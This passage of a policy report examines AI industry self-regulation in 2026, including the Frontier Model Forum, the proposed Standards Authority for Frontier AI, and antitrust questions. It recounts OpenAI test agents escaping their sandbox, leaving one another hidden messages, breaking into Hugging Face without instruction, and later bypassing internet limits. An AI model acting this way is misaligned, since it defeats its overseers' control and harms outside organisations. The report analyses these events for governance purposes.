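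The Forum's own expectations have become more detailed since 2023, but it leaves the substance to each company. Whether the rules become stricter or looser therefore depends mostly on the members' frameworks.

### Keeping public promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring scheme to assess how well 16 companies had kept the eight commitments from 2023, based on what the companies had made public about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

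The scores are best read as a measure of how open companies were about the commitments, because the study could measure only what they disclosed. A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights, since companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements quiet. A high score can also overstate a company's safety. Less than a year after the study appeared, the company with the highest score lost control of its own AI agents during a test.

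The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has called for a pause in advanced AI development, grades companies on safety more broadly. Its *Wrapping up 2025* reported that companies' practices still fell short of emerging global standards despite their public commitments. Many companies partly followed those standards, but with varying depth and quality. The institute also found that every company it reviewed was racing towards AI more capable than people without an explicit plan for controlling it. The institute is not a neutral judge, but its finding about uneven practice agrees with that of Wang and colleagues, who used a different method.

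### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained one of the strictest promises any AI developer had made. If a model became too capable for the company's safeguards, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up, regardless of what other companies were doing.

Anthropic removed its earlier commitment to pause development in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version relies more on published plans for improving safety and regular reports about risk. Few companies hold a significant lead for long in a race as close as that of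 2026, so the remaining promise to pause will rarely apply.

There is a serious argument for the change. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that taking any one company out of the race would slow AI progress by less than 10 per cent. The company's researchers would probably move to rivals, cloud providers would sell its computing power to someone else, and the most careful company would lose its influence. On this view, a company should announce that it will slow down if the others do, and press governments to arrange a joint slowdown.

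The argument may be right, but it is about competition, and the danger had not shrunk. Anthropic had no evidence comparable to the experiments that supported the NIH's looser rules for *E. coli* K-12. In June 2026, less than four months after dropping the pledge, it warned that AI systems might be closer to improving themselves than many people thought. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic evidently still thought a pause might be necessary but no longer promised to pause alone.

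Anthropic did not break any published Forum rule by changing its policy. The entry criteria require a process that may delay deployment, and the company still had one. A stricter consortium could have required members to justify any weakening of their frameworks. It could also have turned one company's pledge into a joint one, which would have met the objection about losing ground to rivals. However, rivals that agree to slow production risk an antitrust case, which may be one reason nobody tried a joint pledge.

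### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, escaped that environment and reached the internet. While searching for answers to the test, and without any human instruction to do so, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and login credentials.

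Nearly 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026). They were supposed to be working separately but had found a way to leave one another messages.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first, announcing in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. The company did not know which model was responsible, and it had told the police. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) told the public about its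 role on 21 July.

Disclosure came quickly, within two days of the alarm, but the alarm itself was late. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had noticed in late May that an agent was using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system and let the tests resume, and agents reached the internet again within days. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

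Whereas the NIH Guidelines had required two kinds of barrier, OpenAI deliberately lowered one, the safeguards in the models, and relied mostly on the other. Testing a model's full ability may require this, but the remaining barrier most needs to be strong when the other is lowered. Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* that industry critics attribute many of that year's incidents to lapses in the companies' own security. OpenAI's account of this case largely supports them, although the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws.

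OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike and asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page technical report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That week covered most of the break-in but not the warnings in May or the company's response after 19 July. Publishing the analysis was much more open than INPO's practice in nuclear power. But INPO inspects plants whether or not they have had an accident, whereas OpenAI chose its investigators and the period they would examine.

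The Forum had no visible part in any of this. OpenAI's July disclosure named outside advisers but did not mention the Forum, and by 10 September the Forum had listed no statement, brief or review about the breach. OpenAI may have warned the other members privately, since the agreement's third category covers agents acting without human control. But Hugging Face, the company under attack, was not a member, so even a prompt warning would not have reached it through this channel.

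When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack using leading commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. The Forum was well placed to set up a common emergency procedure among its members, which could have provided such access on the first day, whichever company's model was involved.

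The Forum's main new safety product that autumn was a method for scoring jailbreaks that could help people carry out cyberattacks, which it presented in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. An assessor considers how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, and how easy it is to use and discover. Anthropic had already published its own draft of such a scale. A shared version should help companies decide which flaws to fix first. The Forum invited public comments until 21 December 2026. The framework deals with a different danger from the one at Hugging Face, where the agents had not needed a jailbreak because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself.

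### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI restricted access to the model that had done most of the damage and delayed training runs for its most advanced systems. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on models meant for release. According to OpenAI's own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

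A second pause followed within a month. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models used software tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

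Other members also paused or delayed work. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. It halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

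These decisions are the best evidence for the voluntary approach. At least three of the six members delayed valuable work, apparently without a legal order, while rivals could continue. In terms of the compliance condition for a self-regulating club, the companies stopped even though the cost *c* was high and the Forum's penalty was zero.

But each of them had other reasons to stop. A company whose agents attack outsiders may lose customers and face lawsuits and new laws, and in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach. The threat of government action may have pushed them to act, as it did the advertising self-regulators in Ogus's survey. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped after their models had harmed somebody, whereas Berg's committee asked for a pause in 1974 before any known accident.

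The companies also paused separately, each deciding what to stop, for how long, and what would count as safe enough to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August without needing outside approval, and three weeks later another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions. One repeat does not show that the restart was reckless, but an independent reviewer would have had good reason to ask what had changed.

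### The Forum's case for a narrow role

The Frontier Model Forum never claimed to be a regulator, and it defends its limits in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The brief separates these three tasks. Companies share information continuously and voluntarily to prevent harm. They report incidents to a public authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Responding to an incident means containing it, which is mainly the affected company's job.

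The Forum takes on only the first task. It argues that companies will say less if a frank conversation could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an advantage for a rival, and that a short list of serious risks brings together the people who can fix a problem, while a broad exchange would send them too many trivial messages. INPO makes a similar case for confidentiality in nuclear power, which the Forum names among the industries AI developers can learn from. But INPO also inspects and rates plants, and a federal regulator can close them. The Forum has adopted only the confidentiality, which demands the least of its members.

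The Forum's narrow role is reasonable if somebody else has the power to inspect and punish. Governments were only beginning to build such a system in 2026, and three of the Forum's founders were reported in September to be planning a stronger standards body. The Forum planned to try sharing information with other AI companies and to explore sharing it with governments. That would improve its coverage, though members would still decide what to share.

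The brief, dated 12 May 2026, also recommends leaving most near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels, because broad reporting duties could swamp regulators with minor events. According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, one of its agents left the first note on the improvised message board that same day. Two weeks later, a team at OpenAI saw signs of this activity, the kind of early warning the Forum had in mind. The security staff who handled OpenAI's July outage did not learn of the warning's significance, so it is doubtful that a voluntary channel would have carried it to the company's competitors.

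## The plan for an AI industry standards authority, 2026

The Frontier Model Forum left inspection and punishment to others, but at the start of 2026 no American body had clear power to test a new AI model and stop its release. In June the federal government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no rules or precedent to go by. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so at first it offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) quotes Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calling the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call".

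The episode gave developers a commercial reason to want rules, because a company can plan a launch around a month of tests but not around an order that arrives overnight. Hassabis also had a safety reason. He told Axios that within 18 months open-source models might have dangerous cyber capabilities, and more serious biological and nuclear ones, that no government could control.

The Forum was poorly placed to do the testing because its budget was too small and Meta, whose chief executive has questioned new AI regulation, has a seat on its board. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of American reporting, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a body that had more power to carry out its standards and took a direct part in testing.

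### Hassabis's proposal

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July 2026, proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of brokers that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would provide most of the money. Hassabis wants the funding to be substantial because the body would have to hire leading researchers and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests.

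The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. Any organisation whose model passed the thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab", whether the model was American or foreign, open or closed. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

A Frontier Lab would hand over its new model up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards when acting as an agent. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. If someone found a critical flaw after release, the lab would work with the body to fix it.

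At first the body would consult the companies when writing its tests. Later it would write them independently and keep them secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it any safer. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months.

Submission would at first be voluntary. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

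The plan's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could submit its model two days before launch and still comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule. It is also unclear how independent the board would be. Axios reports that Hassabis envisions an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. His essay says only that the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, which would allow company executives to hold a majority.

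The essay also leaves open who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now directs the safety research organisation LawZero, understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but criticised it. Bengio wanted a clear, precise plan for making the scheme mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Without a deadline or criteria for ending the voluntary stage, a company that benefits from it can always argue that the protocol needs more work.

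The larger gap is that Hassabis ties testing to release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, so a check in the month before launch might have come too late. Under his plan, the standards body would only encourage companies to maintain strong internal cybersecurity. Kahn points out another limit, that a rule about selling models in the American market would not stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own use.

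The proposal was popular. Mustafa Suleyman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", which fell short of an endorsement. Even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

### Amodei's federal agency

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for something tougher a month earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (2026) reports that he called on 10 June for compulsory external audits and for government power to stop dangerous models. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if designed badly. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines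 can fly it.

Anthropic turned this into a detailed framework, which The Decoder describes. The rules would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and that also meet a size threshold, such as earning more than $500 million from AI. A government agency could block a model before release or withdraw it afterwards.

Sacks called this "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same limits, moved ahead. Fortune (2026) correctly replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation, but Sacks's point about delay still has some merit, because a new model may lead its rivals by only a few months. If the lead is three months, a 30-day review uses up a third of it. The loss is much smaller if every competitor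 faces the same review, which is an argument for making the rule compulsory.

A public agency would not necessarily be more independent of AI companies than an industry authority. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Any AI regulator, public or private, would depend on the companies at first because they have much of the expertise and most of the computing power, but a public agency would have the advantage of being able to order a company to stop.

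OpenAI, Altman's company, took a third position on 2 June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that it wanted a federal law and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests some frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the three chief executives nonetheless all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release, and a US-led body that could limit access to the most dangerous systems. They differed mainly over who should hold that power.

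### How the White House order stalled

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to adopt a plan close to Hassabis's. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a self-regulatory body under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them, which makes it a less odd choice than it looks.

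The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan then stalled. Two accounts of why, both based on unnamed sources, differ in emphasis. 李 reports that progress stopped after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia objected in public. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both may be right, since public opposition from two powerful executives would have strengthened the doubters in the White House.

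The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus in the industry before the government became involved. If consensus means that everyone must agree, the company that wants the weakest rules gets to set them. The three companies chose to begin without Meta and Nvidia rather than wait for them to change their minds.

The strongest evidence of the plan is OpenAI's statement on 15 September that it was working with other leading companies on a standards body, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the discussions began before 12 September, when Amodei published an essay asking companies to coordinate their testing and auditing.

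The details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Other outlets repeated the story, which does not confirm it. Stan notes that his publication had not verified it, and the companies did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

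### What the authority would do

By these accounts, SAFA would have four main jobs:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- writing guidelines for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out what the companies' existing voluntary commitments require in practice
- setting qualifications for the independent auditors who examine models and companies

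It would also choose the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation.

The work on commitments may be useful because each Forum member writes its own safety framework, so two companies can promise to protect their models against theft and mean different things. A shared definition would let an auditor check whether each company had kept its promise. Common qualifications for auditors would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly but incompetent one.

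The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to run additional tests. They also had reason to doubt CAISI's stability, since its director resigned in July after about three months, amid a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI. But if SAFA takes over the testing, the government has less reason to build the expertise it would later need to supervise SAFA. Meanwhile, OpenAI was publicly asking for a stronger CAISI. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also backed Appia, a separate effort to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. The companies will have to explain how these bodies fit together.

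SAFA's membership was also undecided. 李 reports that the working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them once their models passed the threshold. No one had specified what SAFA could do to a company that ignored its standards.

| | Amodei, June 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
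|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | A federal agency | An industry-funded body with independent experts on its board | The companies, with leaders still to be chosen |
| Who would oversee it | Congress and the courts, as for other agencies | The federal government | Nobody at first |
| Tests before release | Compulsory | Voluntary, then compulsory | Outside testers, and possibly SAFA itself |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | Yes, once tests are compulsory | Not set out |

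The working group had considered well-known people to lead the authority. Asianet Newsable names Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden, as possible chief executives. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. According to 李, some of the candidates had not yet been approached.

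Choosing one leader from each party's administration would help SAFA in Washington. The possible scientific advisers raise harder questions about independence. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Beth Barnes founded METR, which examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach and would presumably be a candidate for accreditation as an auditor. Both know the subject very well, and few people with their knowledge are without ties to AI companies. Strict recusal rules would deal with part of the problem.

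### The charge of a cartel

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, says the plan amounts to a cartel. The worry is that three market leaders will write standards that suit themselves and call them safety rules. Companies have misused standard-setting this way before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires in buildings, packed a National Fire Protection Association meeting with 230 people to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code, and won by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law, even though the association was private and plastic's fire risk was a legitimate subject for debate.

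Hassabis answers that any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model, and that anyone below the threshold would be exempt. The exemption protects small companies only until they reach the threshold, when testing could take a larger share of their revenue than of a big company's. In an invented example where testing a model costs $10 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on the test, while one with $200 million would spend 5 per cent. SAFA could avoid this by charging fees in proportion to revenue, as FINRA partly does, and by giving smaller developers votes on the standards. Neither measure appears in the reports.

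Testers might also reasonably ask open-source developers for more evidence before release, because a developer cannot recall published weights, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter when a tester finds a flaw. Such a rule could be sensible for safety and also benefit three companies that sell access to closed models. Independent board members could help distinguish the safety reasons for a rule from the commercial ones, so it matters whether the board has only a few of them or a majority.

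Cohere later signed an international declaration in Paris that asks developers to follow common technical standards, so it probably objects to who would control the standards rather than to having them.

Zuckerberg and Huang also have commercial interests. Meta has released open-weight models, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so a coordinated slowdown could reduce its sales. These interests don't make them wrong, just as the three companies' interest in predictable rules doesn't make SAFA a bad idea. But on 29 September Meta and Nvidia signed a weaker accord at the White House that provides for outside audits, so they apparently accept audits, at least when nobody can enforce the results.

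### Antitrust law

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Lawyers who think much safety cooperation is already lawful can point to this distinction, because companies that warn one another about a security flaw, or agree on how to test for one, still compete on price and quality.

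A 2004 law gives standards bodies some further protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standard-setting, and a body that notifies the government in advance is not liable for the usual triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. SAFA would therefore have a legal reason to admit the outsiders whom Cohere and others want included. The law does not protect the companies that take part in a standards body, so Google or OpenAI could still be sued for triple damages.

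Nobody can be sure how a court would treat an agreement to hold back a product. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern within AI companies that working with rivals will attract antitrust scrutiny, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what is allowed. According to an article in Lawfare, this uncertainty discourages useful cooperation, and a coordinated pause is perhaps the most valuable safety measure the industry could take and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

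Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is suspicious of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. His suspicion is reasonable because an exemption broad enough to protect a pause for safety would also protect a pause that benefited the market leaders. If three companies stopped releasing new models for six months, customers would keep paying for the old ones while the companies saved the cost of developing replacements.

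Most of SAFA's reported work doesn't need an antitrust exemption. The companies can already describe a specific agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. An exemption would matter only if SAFA took up Hassabis's idea of coordinating a slowdown. In that case, Congress could limit the exemption to pauses that have an end date and that a public official approved in advance. The companies would then need the government oversight that SAFA was designed to operate without.

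### Nobody above the authority

The three companies took FINRA as their model for SAFA. Brokers must join FINRA by law, but no law requires AI developers to join SAFA, so a member that failed a test could resign and release its model anyway. Kahn reports that critics find even FINRA, which the SEC oversees, too lenient towards the firms that pay for it.

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. According to 李's summary, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. The Forum's record gives this criticism some support, since its founders promised common standards in 2023 and three of them were planning another body to write standards in 2026.

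Supporters can reply that the companies asked for a public overseer and the White House declined for the time being. Asianet Newsable reports that some company representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later. A working body with tests and trained auditors would give a future regulator something to build on, much as the gene synthesis companies' protocol did for DNA screening. In that case, however, the government took almost twenty years to add independent checks.

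Existing law could also help enforce SAFA's standards. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, so a developer that advertised its compliance with the standards while ignoring them would take a legal risk. This would work only against companies that claim to comply, and only if the standards are public and specific enough for someone to prove a breach.

### The White House Accord and the state laws

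Five days after The Information's report, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Accord included three companies that were not planning SAFA, but its commitments were less demanding than those planned for SAFA.

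Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, single-page text. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, outside audits and oversight by its board. The controls apply during training as well as after release, and are meant partly to stop models from hacking or gaining unauthorized access to systems. They address the Hugging Face breach more directly than Hassabis's pre-release tests do. But a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the Accord. The audits could be more meaningful if the signatories chose auditors who met SAFA's qualifications.

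CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that a federal task force met on 15 October and set up a working group on implementing the Accord. One committee will look at how developers should warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks, which overlaps with SAFA's planned guidelines on incidents. Ferguson leads another committee, on law enforcement. The task force has only 120 days, so it will need to work quickly if its reporting system and SAFA's are to match.

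State laws are narrower but binding. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amodei lists both, along with Illinois's SB 315, among the transparency laws Anthropic supported, and argues that the risks have since outgrown them. These laws require a company to follow its own framework but largely let it decide how strict that framework is. SAFA could set a common standard for strictness, which a state could then enforce.

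OpenAI's blueprint would copy the three state laws into federal law and then stop the states from making their own. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this "reverse federalism". Developers would have one set of rules, and people in the other 47 states would gain some protection. But Congress could weaken the rules later, when the states can no longer replace them. Congress also has other proposals to consider, including the FRONTIER Act and a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

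### Agreements beyond the United States

In November a group of governments and AI companies backed a declaration in Paris on AI safety and security. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of danger and shut systems down when they go wrong. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Google's absence is awkward for SAFA because Google is one of its three founders and the other two signed.

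The declaration contains some practical ideas. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* describes a planned public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that people could compare different companies' models. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* compares the declaration's plan for incident records to an aircraft's black box. Developers would keep the instructions an AI system received, the tools it used and its intermediate decisions, so that an investigator could reconstruct a breach without relying on the company's account. But the text sets no penalties or deadlines and names no authority that could order a model to be shut down. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but that it would never work without regulators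 to follow up. Australia plans to create its own regulator.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers share limits on capability as well as common tests. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, it argued that a company that stopped would give rivals the lead. A shared limit would answer that argument, but it would be harder to enforce than any of SAFA's reported functions. If four developers agreed not to build a model that could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, someone would have to test for that ability during training, because a company that tested only before release might already have built such a model. A developer that secretly broke the agreement could gain a large advantage, so the others would want inspectors inside its laboratories. Developers outside the agreement, including those in China, could still exceed the limit. An agreement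 among competitors to stop improving their products would also need especially clear protection from antitrust law, which only a government can give.

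## Who has the right to set the rules: scientists, firms and the public

Critics of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI object largely to who would run it. Many people would accept the same rules more readily from scientists, usually because they believe that scientists gain less from lax rules than companies do, debate more openly, and have more of the public's trust. The history of recombinant DNA gives each belief some support, but less than people often assume.

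### What scientists stood to gain

The 1974 pause is the best evidence that scientists can put safety ahead of their own interests. Paul Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that it had won the public's trust because the scientists who warned of the risks had the most reason to want to be left alone. A warning is believable when the researchers who give it have to give up their own experiments.

The scientists who had called for a pause in recombinant DNA research then helped decide when it could resume. In *CRISPR Democracy*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) object that the recommendations of the 1975 Asilomar conference came from those who stood to gain most from permissive rules. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists were making public policy "in private". They also say that Americans dominated the meeting, with a "sprinkling" of Europeans and nobody from the developing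 world. About a third of the 150 participants came from abroad, so "sprinkling" is unfair, but nearly all the participants were scientists.

The Asilomar agenda was also narrow. According to Jasanoff and colleagues, the organisers explicitly excluded ethics and biosecurity, and participants did not discuss industrial production, patents or the effects on farmers. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), wrote that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends". Sheldon Krimsky makes a similar complaint in *Genetic Alchemy*. Jasanoff and colleagues see the later fights over genetically modified crops as the public reopening questions that were excluded at Asilomar. A broader meeting in 1975 might not have prevented those fights, which were also about trade and large seed companies, but it would have let farmers and ecologists be heard earlier.

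Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser, answered in 1995 that they had left ethics out partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were still speculative, whereas the danger to health seemed urgent. Singer (1977) also told California legislators that scientists around the world were taking precautions even though nobody had shown that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism.

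This defence is reasonable for the genetic alteration of people, which was decades away. It is weaker for weapons, because the treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the Asilomar conference. It is weaker still for commerce, because Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, three months before the conference, and Herbert Boyer co-founded Genentech 14 months after it.

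Other leading scientists soon had companies too. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist who defended the research before the Cambridge City Council in 1976, founded the Genetics Institute, a company, a few years later. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and co-founder of the biotechnology company Biogen, feared that Cambridge's rules would delay his work, so he carried out important cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. Scheffler (2025) describes both cases in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. Scientists without a company still had careers to protect. David Baltimore complained to the provost of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about local limits on his research and wrote, "We need to be cloning now."

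University scientists did have one advantage over company employees, the freedom to oppose their employer. Harvard biologists such as Ruth Hubbard and Carroll Williams publicly questioned a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build, and scientists worried about the work invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. Tenured professors can do this without losing their jobs, but AI company employees who publicly dispute a safety decision have much less protection.

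### How open the arguments were

Asilomar was not very open, since participants came by invitation and reporters held their stories until the end. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) was much more open. It met in public, and NIH later published collections of the letters, transcripts and other documents behind its decisions, so outsiders could find out who had objected to a rule and how NIH had answered.

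| Body | What outsiders can read | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | Rules, minutes, proposed changes and public comments | Companies' trade secrets |
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Its screening protocol | Its pathogen database and members' screening results |
| Frontier Model Forum | Entry criteria, issue briefs and technical reports | Its charter, the full information-sharing agreement and the number of warnings exchanged |
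| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | General descriptions of its inspections | Reports and ratings for each plant |
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority | Rules and brokers' disciplinary records | Much of its routine examination work |

The RAC's openness was due partly to a 1972 federal law, which requires most government advisory committees to meet in public and keep minutes, whether or not their members are scientists. FINRA, an industry-funded body, also publishes more about individual offenders than NIH did in the 1970s, when a reporter had to uncover the violation at the University of California, San Francisco.

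Consortia need to keep dangerous sequences and working jailbreaks from attackers, but that does not justify hiding how they reach decisions. The Frontier Model Forum could publish minutes with the technical details removed and name the members that objected to a recommendation.

Public review can also disappear. NIH (1996) proposed to cut the RAC from 25 members to 15 and end its power to approve individual gene therapy trials, though the committee would still discuss new kinds of trial in public. In December 2019 a successor committee with a different role replaced the RAC. Third World Network (2020), an advocacy group, complained that, with limited exceptions, no national body now reviews proposed genetic engineering experiments. NIH had a reasonable argument for the change in medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration already reviews gene therapy trials, but that argument does not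 apply to other kinds of experiment.

### Whom the public trusts

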